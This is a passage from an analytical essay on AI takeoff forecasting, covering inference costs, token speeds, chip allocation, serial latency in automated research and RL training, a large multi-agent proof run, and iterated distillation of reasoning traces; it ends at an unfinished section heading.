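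Nobody has measured r for AI research, but current use suggests that 10 is low. An r of 10 amounts to 288,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates from press reports that Meta's employees average about a million output tokens a day. Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are about 3.5 and 17 times the 288,000 tokens, and these employees still do part of the work themselves. But some of their tokens are probably used for work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

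In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord points out that a developer can use 1,000 times the normal amount of thinking on hard problems and the normal amount on the rest. If 1% of tasks get the larger amount, average use rises 11-fold. The number of AI copies the developer can run then falls by a factor of 11, instead of the factor of 1,000 that would apply if every task got the larger amount.

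### The memory cost of long contexts

The formula treats every token as needing the same computing resources, but a token needs more when it follows a longer text. To generate each token, a model uses stored results, called the key-value (KV) cache, from all the text before it. Chips have to hold this cache in memory and read it again for every token.

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025. These 3.4 million chips provided about 40% of global AI computing power. The estimate assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The last two columns convert Epoch's totals into numbers of workers.

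| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | Workers at 10 tokens per second | Workers at 300 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2 billion | 67 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 600 million | 20 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 50 million | 1.7 million |

Longer inputs alone reduce the number of workers by a factor of 40. The model has to process more text before it can answer, and part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length. The cache also grows, from about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens to about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000. Kimi's design compresses the cache, so many other models would need more memory for it.

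Research agents would probably be at the long end of this range. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test based on real coding sessions, which run for up to 200 turns and can exceed 100,000 tokens. An agent that keeps its cache between turns processes only the new text each time, so Epoch AI's lowest figure may be too low for such work. But the cache then takes up memory even while the agent waits. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, and the model's weights take up half a terabyte. The rest can hold about 2,900 sessions of 128,000 tokens each. SemiAnalysis reports that long conversations force operators to move caches to slower memory. The cache of an AI researcher that waits hours for an experiment would be a good candidate to move.

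Utilisation also depends on speed. In the Artificial Analysis test, a system that serves more agents at once produces more tokens in total, but each agent gets them more slowly. A laboratory that wants its AI researchers to work faster therefore has to run fewer of them.

Memory and software improvements have recently made the world's capacity to run AI agents grow faster than its computing power. In the year to late 2026, capacity grew 4.6x and computing power grew 2.6x, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A takeoff model that scales the number of copies with computing power alone would have left out more than a third of the growth in capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale.

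### The falling price of a fixed capability

Reasoning makes the best available performance more expensive, but the cost of any given level of performance falls quickly afterwards. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token for models of equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But the price per token doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

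Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. Among the models with the best combinations of price and performance, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The tests covered science, mathematics and software engineering, though the software result rests on only 21 data points.

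Part of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which sell close to cost because any company can run them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about 3x a year. This is the relevant figure for a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, because lower profit margins don't let a chip do more work and better chips help only a developer that buys them.

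Tadepalli relies mainly on the same research for running efficiency and pools it with estimates of training efficiency, which gives a baseline of about 2.5x a year and a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. Research staff at frontier laboratories grew about 2.4x a year over a similar period. These rates imply that each doubling of research effort yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the threshold of one for a self-sustaining acceleration. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency was a tighter constraint than the range of tasks AI can do. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing everything else in the calibration would.

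The price of reaching a given score also falls at very different rates depending on the score. Gundlach and colleagues found that on GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31x a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7x a year for the lowest. The price of new capabilities may therefore fall fastest just after they appear, when developers have had little time to make them efficient.

In February 2026, Epoch AI also estimated the overall price decline at very roughly 5x to 10x a year. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 used far fewer tokens than o4-mini, but each token cost more, so the total cost of getting about the same score fell only threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. In the copies formula, r fell a lot while f probably rose. Epoch AI says one cause of the decline is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's reasoning. It warns that heavily distilled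 models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so prices for real work may be falling more slowly.

Meanwhile, the newest models keep getting more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold per year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but that prices for flagship models showed almost no trend. Reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models. A developer that always uses its best model might therefore run fewer copies each year, even as last year's model becomes cheap enough to run in huge numbers.

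### The first human-level systems

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that the first human-level AI would have less immediate impact if it required a lot of inference compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. If a developer reaches human level by using 100 times more inference compute, those chips can run only 1% as many copies. The system might also cost more than the people it could replace. The developer then couldn't rent chips for more copies with large profits from the first ones, and researchers and political leaders would have some time to examine the system before it changed the economy.

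In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord later looked for evidence that costs were approaching this point. He took costs per hour of human working time from METR's chart of time horizons against spending. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of an hour and a half. Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its most efficient point and $13 an hour near its limit. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising, but warned that METR had based its prices for OpenAI's newer models on o1's, which may have made the newer models look several times too expensive.

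A critic of Ord's estimate recalculated costs from METR's individual runs and found them much lower. Ord divided the budget needed to reach a given time horizon by that horizon. This biases the estimate upward, because success on much longer tasks helps to raise the horizon and the budget has to cover those tasks too. GPT-5's median cost for completing a task of one to two hours was $1.29. Across recent models, successful work near the time horizon cost about 3% of what a person would charge, with no upward trend. The critic's method has the opposite bias, because models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. It is still better evidence about cost per task, since it uses the cost of completed work. On these software tasks, AI labour still cost far less than human labour.

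One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters accepts that new capabilities can be expensive at first, but replies that they reliably become cheap soon afterwards. The forecaster cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which achieved high scores on a software test with about a fifth of the tokens that Sonnet 4.5 had needed two months earlier, at 1 to 1.7 times the price per token. The project's definition of an Automated Coder also includes cost. If AI could match human programmers in 2031 but didn't become affordable until 2035, the model would date the Automated Coder to 2035.

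This definition avoids announcing a milestone that has no practical effect, but the forecaster still has to estimate how long the expensive phase lasts. If a system first costs m times too much and its cost falls by a factor of d each year, the delay is log m / log d years:

| Initial cost relative to an affordable one | Cost falls 3x a year | Cost falls 5x a year | Cost falls 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
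| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |

A delay of one or two years matters little to a forecast that covers decades, but some estimates put an entire takeoff at that length. The price trends also apply only to capabilities that some model already has. A forecast based on the ECI, which uses each model's best score at any thinking budget, will probably date the milestone to the expensive demonstration unless the modeller adds the delay.

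Even while AI researchers are expensive to run, a laboratory could use a few thousand of them on the problems where better ideas are most valuable, including how to make AI cheaper to run. Ord's argument rules out an immediate workforce of millions, but a smaller one could still shorten the delay.

### Competition for chips

Copies of AI researchers also need chips that a company could use for something else. Tadepalli's model assumes that all compute runs automated researchers, leaving out what training and experiments need. In practice, companies divide their chips among final training runs (including RL), experiments, paying customers and AI agents for their own staff.

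Spending figures give a rough idea of how AI companies divide compute between R&D and inference. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60% to 40%. For 2024, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and cites press reports that it spent $1.8 billion on inference, which puts the R&D share over 70%.

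Customers seem to have taken a larger share of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose to $9 billion that year. Epoch AI put the company's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 total. That implies OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025, just over half of it on research and development. Epoch AI estimates that serving customers cost about $4 billion in the last five months of 2025.

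Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to the final training runs of the models it released. The published figures don't show how much of the total was used to run AI agents for researchers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. A year of growth at that rate would be a 4,000-fold increase, so within a few years at most, the growth would have to slow or the agents would crowd out other uses of compute.

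The result in the earlier example depends heavily on these choices. For a plausible division, suppose utilisation is 30%, research and development gets 60% of the chips, and a quarter of those go to AI researchers.

| Assumption added | Workers |
|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP per second, fully used, at 10 tokens per second | 500 million |
| 30 times more tokens for the same work | 17 million |
| 30% utilisation | 5 million |
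| 15% of chips for AI researchers | 750,000 |

The last number is less than a five-hundredth of the first, but still far larger than any laboratory's staff. It leaves much less room for a further increase in thinking. If matching a top researcher took another 100 times more tokens, the number of AI workers would fall to 7,500, comparable to the human staff of a large laboratory.

The division of chips between AI researchers and experiments would also change as the researchers improved. Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of AI labour multiplied by the square root of the compute used for experiments. The laboratory should then give half its chips to each, however much compute AI labour requires. If each worker needs 30 times more tokens, AI labour falls 30-fold but output falls only by the square root of 30, or about 5.5-fold. If labour and experiments are poorer substitutes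 than this, the laboratory should move chips from experiments to labour, and output falls further. When there are too few chips to test their ideas, extra copies therefore raise output less than in proportion to their number.

Moving chips from customers to internal research also costs a company revenue. Anthropic earned $4.5 billion in 2025 from $2.7 billion of inference compute, so each dollar of compute it moved would have cost it about $1.67 in revenue. This cost may rise, since Epoch AI estimates in its compute-crunch analysis that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a fixed model grows about 3.4x a year, while rough measures of demand grow about 10x. A company that depends on revenue to pay for its next data centre can't easily turn away customers, unless investors expect automated research to be worth more than the lost revenue.

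A laboratory could also rent more chips. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was still using only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. With enough money, one laboratory could therefore have run several times more copies without any new chips or better software. As the leading companies' share of the world's compute grows, less is left for them to rent.

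## Serial latency as a limit on automated research

Extra chips let a laboratory run more automated researchers, but do much less to make any one of them faster. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. Serial latency is the clock time a task takes because each step must wait for the one before. At 100 tokens a second, a million-token chain of reasoning takes about 2.8 hours. A laboratory with a thousand times as many chips could write a thousand such chains in that time, but it couldn't write a single chain a thousand times faster.

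Takeoff models that add up AI labour into a single total leave out serial latency. Reasoning models make this delay more important because their answers improve with longer chains of thought, which take more time as well as more compute.

### Why one chain is hard to speed up

A model can read faster than it writes. The tokens of a prompt already exist, so the model can process them all at once. Schreiber, of the AI company Aleph Alpha, explains that reading speed depends mainly on how many operations the chip can do per second. To write each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

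In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) calculated how fast models can generate text on given hardware. In the simplest case, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, runs on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The chip reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so it needs about 21 milliseconds to read all the weights and can add at most 47 tokens a second to one chain. The arithmetic for one token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the chip can use each reading of the weights for a batch of about 300 chains without slowing any of them. Ignoring the memory that the chains themselves need, it generates about 14,000 tokens a second in total.

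A developer can speed up each chain by splitting the model across several chips, so that each reads only part of the weights. The chips then have to combine their results about four times in every layer of the network, and they wait while data travels between them. Erdil's approximation is

time per token = 4 × L × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + W / (N × B)

L is the number of layers, N is the number of chips, W is the size of the weights in bytes, and B is the memory bandwidth of one chip. As N grows, reading the weights takes less time but communication between chips takes more. For Meta's open model Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and uses two bytes per parameter, the formula gives about 155 tokens a second on 8 H100s, 234 on 26, and only 162 on 100. A developer with 100 chips would do better to run four copies of the model on 25 chips each, serving four times as many chains at nearly the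 top speed.

At the best number of chips, doubling the memory bandwidth reduces the time per token by about 20%, while halving the communication delay reduces it by about 37%. Erdil concludes that communication between chips limits speed more than memory bandwidth does, as long as the text is short. With long texts, the chips must also read the KV cache, the stored results from earlier tokens. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, this means reading another 36 gigabytes per token for each chain of 100,000 tokens, so faster memory helps more.

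Erdil's rule of thumb is that a model's speed falls with the square root of its number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger writes at a tenth of the speed. The rule covers models that use every parameter for every token. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token slow down less than it predicts for their total size. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports that DeepSeek's model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token, and writes 78 tokens a second.

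Companies serve models more slowly than their hardware allows because they process many users' requests in large batches. In a larger batch, each read of the weights serves more users, but the chips have more data to exchange. Erdil estimates that H100s could run DeepSeek-V3 at up to 215 tokens a second, but that a provider balancing speed against price would choose about 116, with 247 chains in a batch.

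In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* measured 66 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra and 69 for Claude Fable 5.1, both at their highest reasoning effort. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5 generates about 53 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and has a fast mode that is roughly 2.5 times as fast. At these speeds, a million-token chain of reasoning takes between two and just over five hours.

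### What thinking 30 times faster requires

Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion starts when each human researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. If human thought is equivalent to about ten tokens a second, as estimates of the number of AI workers often assume, each system must produce 300 tokens a second. That is about 4.5 times the measured speed of GPT-6 Astra.

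This assumes the AI needs no more tokens than the person to do the same work. If it needs more, and has to write them in a single chain, the required speed rises in proportion.

| Tokens in the chain, relative to a person's | Tokens per second needed to think 30 times faster | Thinking speed at 66 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 300 | 6.6 times a person's |
| 3 times as many | 900 | 2.2 times |
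| 10 times as many | 3,000 | 0.66 times |
| 30 times as many | 9,000 | 0.22 times |

An AI that needs 30 times more tokens would take 4.5 times as long as a person at today's speeds. But only tokens that must be generated one after another add to this delay. Spending the extra tokens on separate attempts reduces the number of copies the laboratory can run but doesn't slow each copy down.

An AI researcher can also work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, which gives it another factor of 4.2. If "30 times" means work per calendar week, an AI that needs as many tokens as a person would need only 71 tokens a second, which the best models nearly reach already. Forethought's phrase "thinking 30X human speed" suggests the stricter requirement of 30 times human speed during each hour of work.

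An AI writing 300 tokens a second would produce the 288,000 tokens of a person's working day in 16 minutes, and 26 million tokens in 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 can take in at most a million tokens, so an AI researcher with the same limit would have to summarize its work and continue from the summary about once an hour. Published examples of long reasoning are much shorter than 26 million tokens. OpenAI said that a version of GPT-5.2 reasoned for roughly 12 hours about one physics problem (quoted in Huschenbeth 2026, *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*). At 50 to 100 tokens a second, that would be 2 to 4 million tokens if the model wrote a single chain of reasoning.

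In Forethought's simple formula for research output, making AI researchers think faster helps more than increasing their number by the same factor, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The pace of software progress rises with the square root of thinking speed and with the 0.3 power of the number of copies. A thirtyfold increase in speed makes progress 5.5 times faster, a thirtyfold increase in copies makes it 2.8 times faster, and both together make it about 15 times faster.

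| Copies per human researcher | Thinking speed relative to a person | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 times | 15 times |
| 136 | 6.6 times | 11 times |
| 900 | Same | 7.7 times |
| 30 | 6.6 times | 7.1 times |

The first three rows have the same total labour, so a laboratory that makes up for slow thinking with more copies loses at most half of the speed-up. Forethought had already allowed for a lower figure, with a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, so current token speeds alone don't contradict its forecast.

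Running copies of a model faster greatly reduces their total output. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an appendix to a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates that 1,000 hypothetical 2027 inference chips could run either 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Making each copy 30 times faster would therefore cut total output by 93%. By Forethought's formula, software progress would be about 12% slower with the fast copies than with the slow ones, so the best setting is probably in between. The speed estimate is optimistic because it assumes that communication between chips is not a bottleneck, whereas Erdil found it to be the main limit.

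Software progress may do little to close the gap. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might allow 1,000 times more copies, each more capable but only four times faster.

### Amdahl's law and the research cycle

AI researchers would also have to wait for things other than their own thoughts. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the total speed-up when only some stages of a job become faster:

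total speed-up = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + ...)

For each stage, f is its original share of the time and s is the factor by which it speeds up. Any stage that doesn't speed up limits the overall speedup, however fast the others become.

As an illustration, suppose a human team needs 100 days to devise a better training method, test it and retrain a model with it.

| Stage | Human team (days) | AI thinking 6.6 times faster | AI thinking 30 times faster | 30 times faster, with shorter runs |
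|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 30 | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding | 30 | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Running experiments | 25 | 25 | 25 | 8.3 |
| Retraining | 15 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Total | 100 | 49 | 42 | 18 |
| Total speed-up | 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

Raising thinking speed from 6.6 to 30 times a person's saves only seven days, and infinitely fast thinking would save just two more. Shorter runs save 24 days. In the last column, the AI researchers cut the time for experiments to a third, for example by using smaller models and stopping unpromising runs early, and halve the length of the training run. Token speed then affects a larger share of the total time, because an AI would need 25 days at 6.6 times human speed and 18 at 30 times.

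Eth and Davidson also name limited compute for experiments and months-long training runs as major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's formula has no fixed limit like the one in Amdahl's law, because it assumes that researchers can always make up for a lack of experiments with more thought. Forethought reports one piece of evidence that they partly can: AI researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought they would progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. But that was a guess about their current work, and it doesn't show how much a laboratory could shorten an experiment by adding thousands of researchers.

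In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Epoch AI economist Trammell proposes a position between the two. Trammell argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more people work at once. In Trammell's model, useful research effort is limited either by the supply of researchers and equipment or by the technology for dividing and recombining their work, whichever is scarcer.

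If this technology improves as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard forecast of an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which case applies to AI. They could give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

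### Ways to reduce the delay

Running attempts in parallel removes the wait for retries. Suppose a million-token reasoning chain has a 1% chance of solving a problem. At 66 tokens a second, one attempt takes 4.2 hours, so a laboratory that makes attempts one at a time needs 17.5 days on average. If it runs 460 attempts at once, it has a 99% chance of at least one success within 4.2 hours. Adding more attempts can't reduce the time below 4.2 hours, and the laboratory needs a reliable way to recognise a successful attempt.

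Teams of agents can also finish a single piece of work sooner if they can divide it into independent parts. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly. But identical copies also tend to have the same biases and miss the same ideas. Trammell therefore expects a large but limited one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together.

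Speculative decoding makes the chain faster. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it reads a prompt. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token and continues. The acceptance rule gives the output the same statistical distribution as the large model would produce alone, so Finn calls the method lossless in *The economics of speculative decoding*. If the large model accepts each token with a probability of 80%, even a very long draft yields only about five tokens per pass. Erdil estimates that the method roughly doubles speed after accounting for the small model's running time. Providers already use it, so current speeds probably include much of this gain.

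Faster chips speed up models less than their specifications suggest. Each new generation of Nvidia chips from the V100 to the H100 raised speed by about 25% at a fixed cost per token, so three more such generations would roughly double it. Groq's chips have about 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth, but they were generally only two to three times as fast as the best service on Nvidia hardware. Cerebras's wafer-sized chips have thousands of times the H100's bandwidth but only 44 gigabytes of memory, so a model with ten trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would need about 114 of them. At the $2 million to $3 million per chip that AI 2027 assumes, they would cost $230 million to $340 million.

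Models can also learn to finish tasks with fewer tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored lower. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used the fewest tokens of any agent in its index of coding tests. One model generation saved almost as much time on these computer tasks as speculative decoding can, though developers may use the saved time on harder problems.

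A fast mode like Opus 5's and three more chip generations would raise output speed from 66 to about 320 tokens a second. That is enough to meet Forethought's assumption if AI researchers need no more tokens than people do, but far short of the 9,000 tokens a second they would need if their reasoning chains were 30 times longer.

### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is the largest published example of AI agents working in parallel on one problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at the same time and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 worked throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 agent-years.

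The true figure may be lower. About 100 agents first spent some 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes only after seeing the Euler solution, so the concentrated effort lasted at most about 38 hours.

The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, or 13 million each. That averages 41 tokens a second per agent over 88 hours, or 95 if they wrote everything in the last 38 hours. Both rates are close to those of public models, so the run was fast mostly because it used many agents, not because each agent wrote unusually fast. At 41 tokens a second, a single agent would have needed about a century to write the same number of tokens.

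Some steps still had to happen in sequence. The Euler result led OpenAI to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and its staff gave the result to the agents they moved to that problem. After groups of agents had explored different approaches, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to collect their most useful insights and pass them on. Writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents used across all problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

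A checkable proof suits this way of working because 9,999 agents can fail as long as one succeeds. Agents can reuse each other's intermediate results once they have verified them, and they don't have to wait for physical processes or long training runs. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the proof is correct.

AI research seldom offers such a test. A better training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one, so the only conclusive check may be a training run that takes weeks and uses much of the laboratory's compute. Ten thousand agents could propose 10,000 methods in a day, but the laboratory could test only a few of them at full scale, and it would need those results before choosing what to test next. Some parts of AI research are closer to mathematics. For example, agents can quickly measure whether a program runs faster on a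 chip, so many of them could work on such problems in parallel.

### Long attempts and RL training

Serial latency also slows the training of reasoning models. In the simplest setup, each round of reinforcement learning updates the model's weights only after the longest attempt finishes. More chips allow more attempts per round but don't shorten this wait.

At 66 tokens a second, the 10,400 rounds of R1-Zero's training would take at least 18 days if the longest attempt in each round were 10,000 tokens long, and at least five years if it were a million. Using tools would add to this time. If each attempt were a research task that included a day of experiments, even 1,000 rounds would take 2.7 years.

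Developers can avoid part of this wait by updating the model while older attempts are still running, which made training much faster in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. But the model then learns from attempts by an outdated version of itself, which limits how old the attempts can be. If a developer allowed attempts to be up to eight updates old, the five years would fall to about seven and a half months, and the 1,000 rounds of day-long tasks would take about four months. Developers can also use fewer rounds with more attempts in each, train on shorter parts of a long task, or score unfinished work.

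A laboratory that wants AI to carry out whole research projects may have enough RL compute and still be unable to use it quickly. The problem grows as models take on longer tasks, because the final reward for each attempt arrives later. It would ease if skills learned on short tasks carried over to long ones.

### A six-month floor on some takeoffs

Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, allows for delays that nobody has yet modeled mathematically. Halstead measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any mental work. Real AI research has many more steps and interacting stages than the project's model, and some of them may have to happen in order. Halstead therefore gives each simulation a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff length of six months. When the minimum applies, a two-month takeoff becomes a six-month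 one, while a two-year takeoff stays the same.

If 40% of the original simulations had a takeoff of less than six months, the adjustment would lower that share to 30%. This correction is modest, and the 25% figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. Halstead's example of a delay forecasters can overlook is the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms. The project's own model left this out until 2026. In the Amdahl's law illustration, six months would allow about four 42-day research cycles or ten 18-day cycles. Whether a few such cycles could take AI from automating programming to outperforming top experts depends on both how long each cycle takes and how much it improves the model.

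## Distillation of reasoning traces as a feedback loop

Distillation lets a developer do part of the computation for long reasoning once, during training, instead of every time someone uses the model. The developer collects traces, which are the reasoning and answers of a model that thinks for a long time, and trains another model on them so that it gets similar results with less computation. If the new model gets even better results when it also thinks for a long time, the developer can repeat the process.

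### The loop and its precedent in Go

In each round, a model makes many long attempts at a set of problems, and a program or a second model selects the good answers. The developer trains a new model, the student, to give answers of that quality with less thinking. The student then gets the long thinking budget, and its best answers become the training data for the next round. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the training step long-to-short distillation, and describes a simpler related method in which a model trains on its own correct solutions.

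In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) calls this cycle iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means using extra inference-time compute to make a model perform better. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and a team led by Thomas Anthony each described the idea in 2017, and DeepMind used it that year in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

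AlphaGo Zero began as a network with random weights. Given a position, the network suggested moves and estimated who would win. DeepMind amplified it with Monte Carlo tree search, which ran the network thousands of times to look ahead before each move. After 25,000 games between two amplified copies, DeepMind trained the network to predict which moves the search chose and who won. The improved network then guided a stronger search in the next 25,000 games.

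Within 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, which Ord estimates was about 1,160 rounds, or one every 50 minutes. Its final Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network scored 3,055, about the level of a professional.

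A 400-point Elo lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, so the 2,130-point gap between the network and its search-assisted version means odds of about 200,000 to one. The network never came close to absorbing everything that search added, but the loop still worked because each better network made the next search stronger.

Ord suggests applying the same process to a language model such as GPT-4o. The developer would amplify it with long reasoning, distil the result into a model that answers as well without the reasoning, and repeat. Each round might take much less time than a new pretraining run. Ord says this would arguably be a form of recursive self-improvement, since the AI's work would improve its own abilities. Earlier examples were mostly in narrow domains such as Go, where the system's other abilities held it back, but a language model might improve its general intelligence.

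Ord cautions that the process might plateau quickly, need a bigger model at every step, take too long per round or work only in areas like mathematics and coding. As of October 2025, Ord had seen no laboratory use it successfully on language models. A less ambitious option is to have reasoning models write proofs, programs and essays, keep the best, and add them to the data for pretraining the next base model. That would relieve a shortage of good text and let pretraining continue to scale.

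In the feedback loop that takeoff models usually describe, AI speeds up progress by doing researchers' work. The distillation loop, once engineers have built it, runs on compute and a supply of problems, and it could raise capability even if the AI contributed no new research ideas. A company could also run many rounds without releasing a model, so outsiders might see only a sudden jump in capability.

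### A simple model of the gain per round

Let K be capability per unit of cost, with capability measured as effective compute. If round n multiplies K by a gain gₙ, then after n rounds

K = K₀ × g₁ × g₂ × ... × gₙ

The table starts with K at 1 and a gain of 2 in the first round, then varies what happens to the gain.

| Rounds completed | Gain stays at 2 | Excess over 1 halves each round | Excess over 1 falls as 1/n | Gain rises 10% each round |
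|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.8 | 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.5 | 6 | 83 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.8 | 11 | 75,000 |

A constant gain produces exponential growth, and a rising gain produces faster than exponential growth. If the gain shrinks quickly towards 1, capability approaches a ceiling, here about 4.8 times the starting level. If it shrinks slowly, capability keeps rising, but by the same amount each round. After two rounds, capability in all four cases is still between 3 and 4.4 times the starting level, so a short experiment can't show which case a developer is in.

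Growth also depends on how long each round takes. If each round doubles capability and takes three months, capability grows 16x in a year. If each round still doubles capability but takes twice as long as the one before, capability grows only in proportion to time. Rounds may well get longer, because harder problems need longer attempts.

The gain itself depends on three quantities:

g = a^s / c

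Long thinking multiplies the model's capability by a. The student retains a share s of that advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale, and each of its answers takes c times as much compute as the previous model's short answers. The gain from a round is then a^s / c. Suppose a is 10, which was Ho and Berg's central estimate for the first reasoning models. A student that retains 70% of the advantage and uses no extra compute gives a gain of 5. If its answers are twice as long, the gain is 2.5. If its answers are twice as long and it retains only 30%, the gain is 1, which means no improvement.

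Selection accuracy affects s, and it matters most on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. Then 95% of accepted answers are correct on problems the model solves half the time, but only 17% are correct on problems it solves once in a hundred attempts. To raise that 17% to 91%, the checker would have to accept only 0.1% of wrong answers.

The supply of new problems matters because only problems that the model solves sometimes, but not nearly always, are useful. With 100 attempts per problem, "sometimes" means at least about 1% of the time. As the model improves, the developer has to keep finding harder problems.

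Go is close to ideal for this kind of feedback loop because the rules clearly determine who won and self-play always supplies an opponent of equal strength. Language models have similar conditions only in parts of mathematics and programming.

### What one round of distillation achieves

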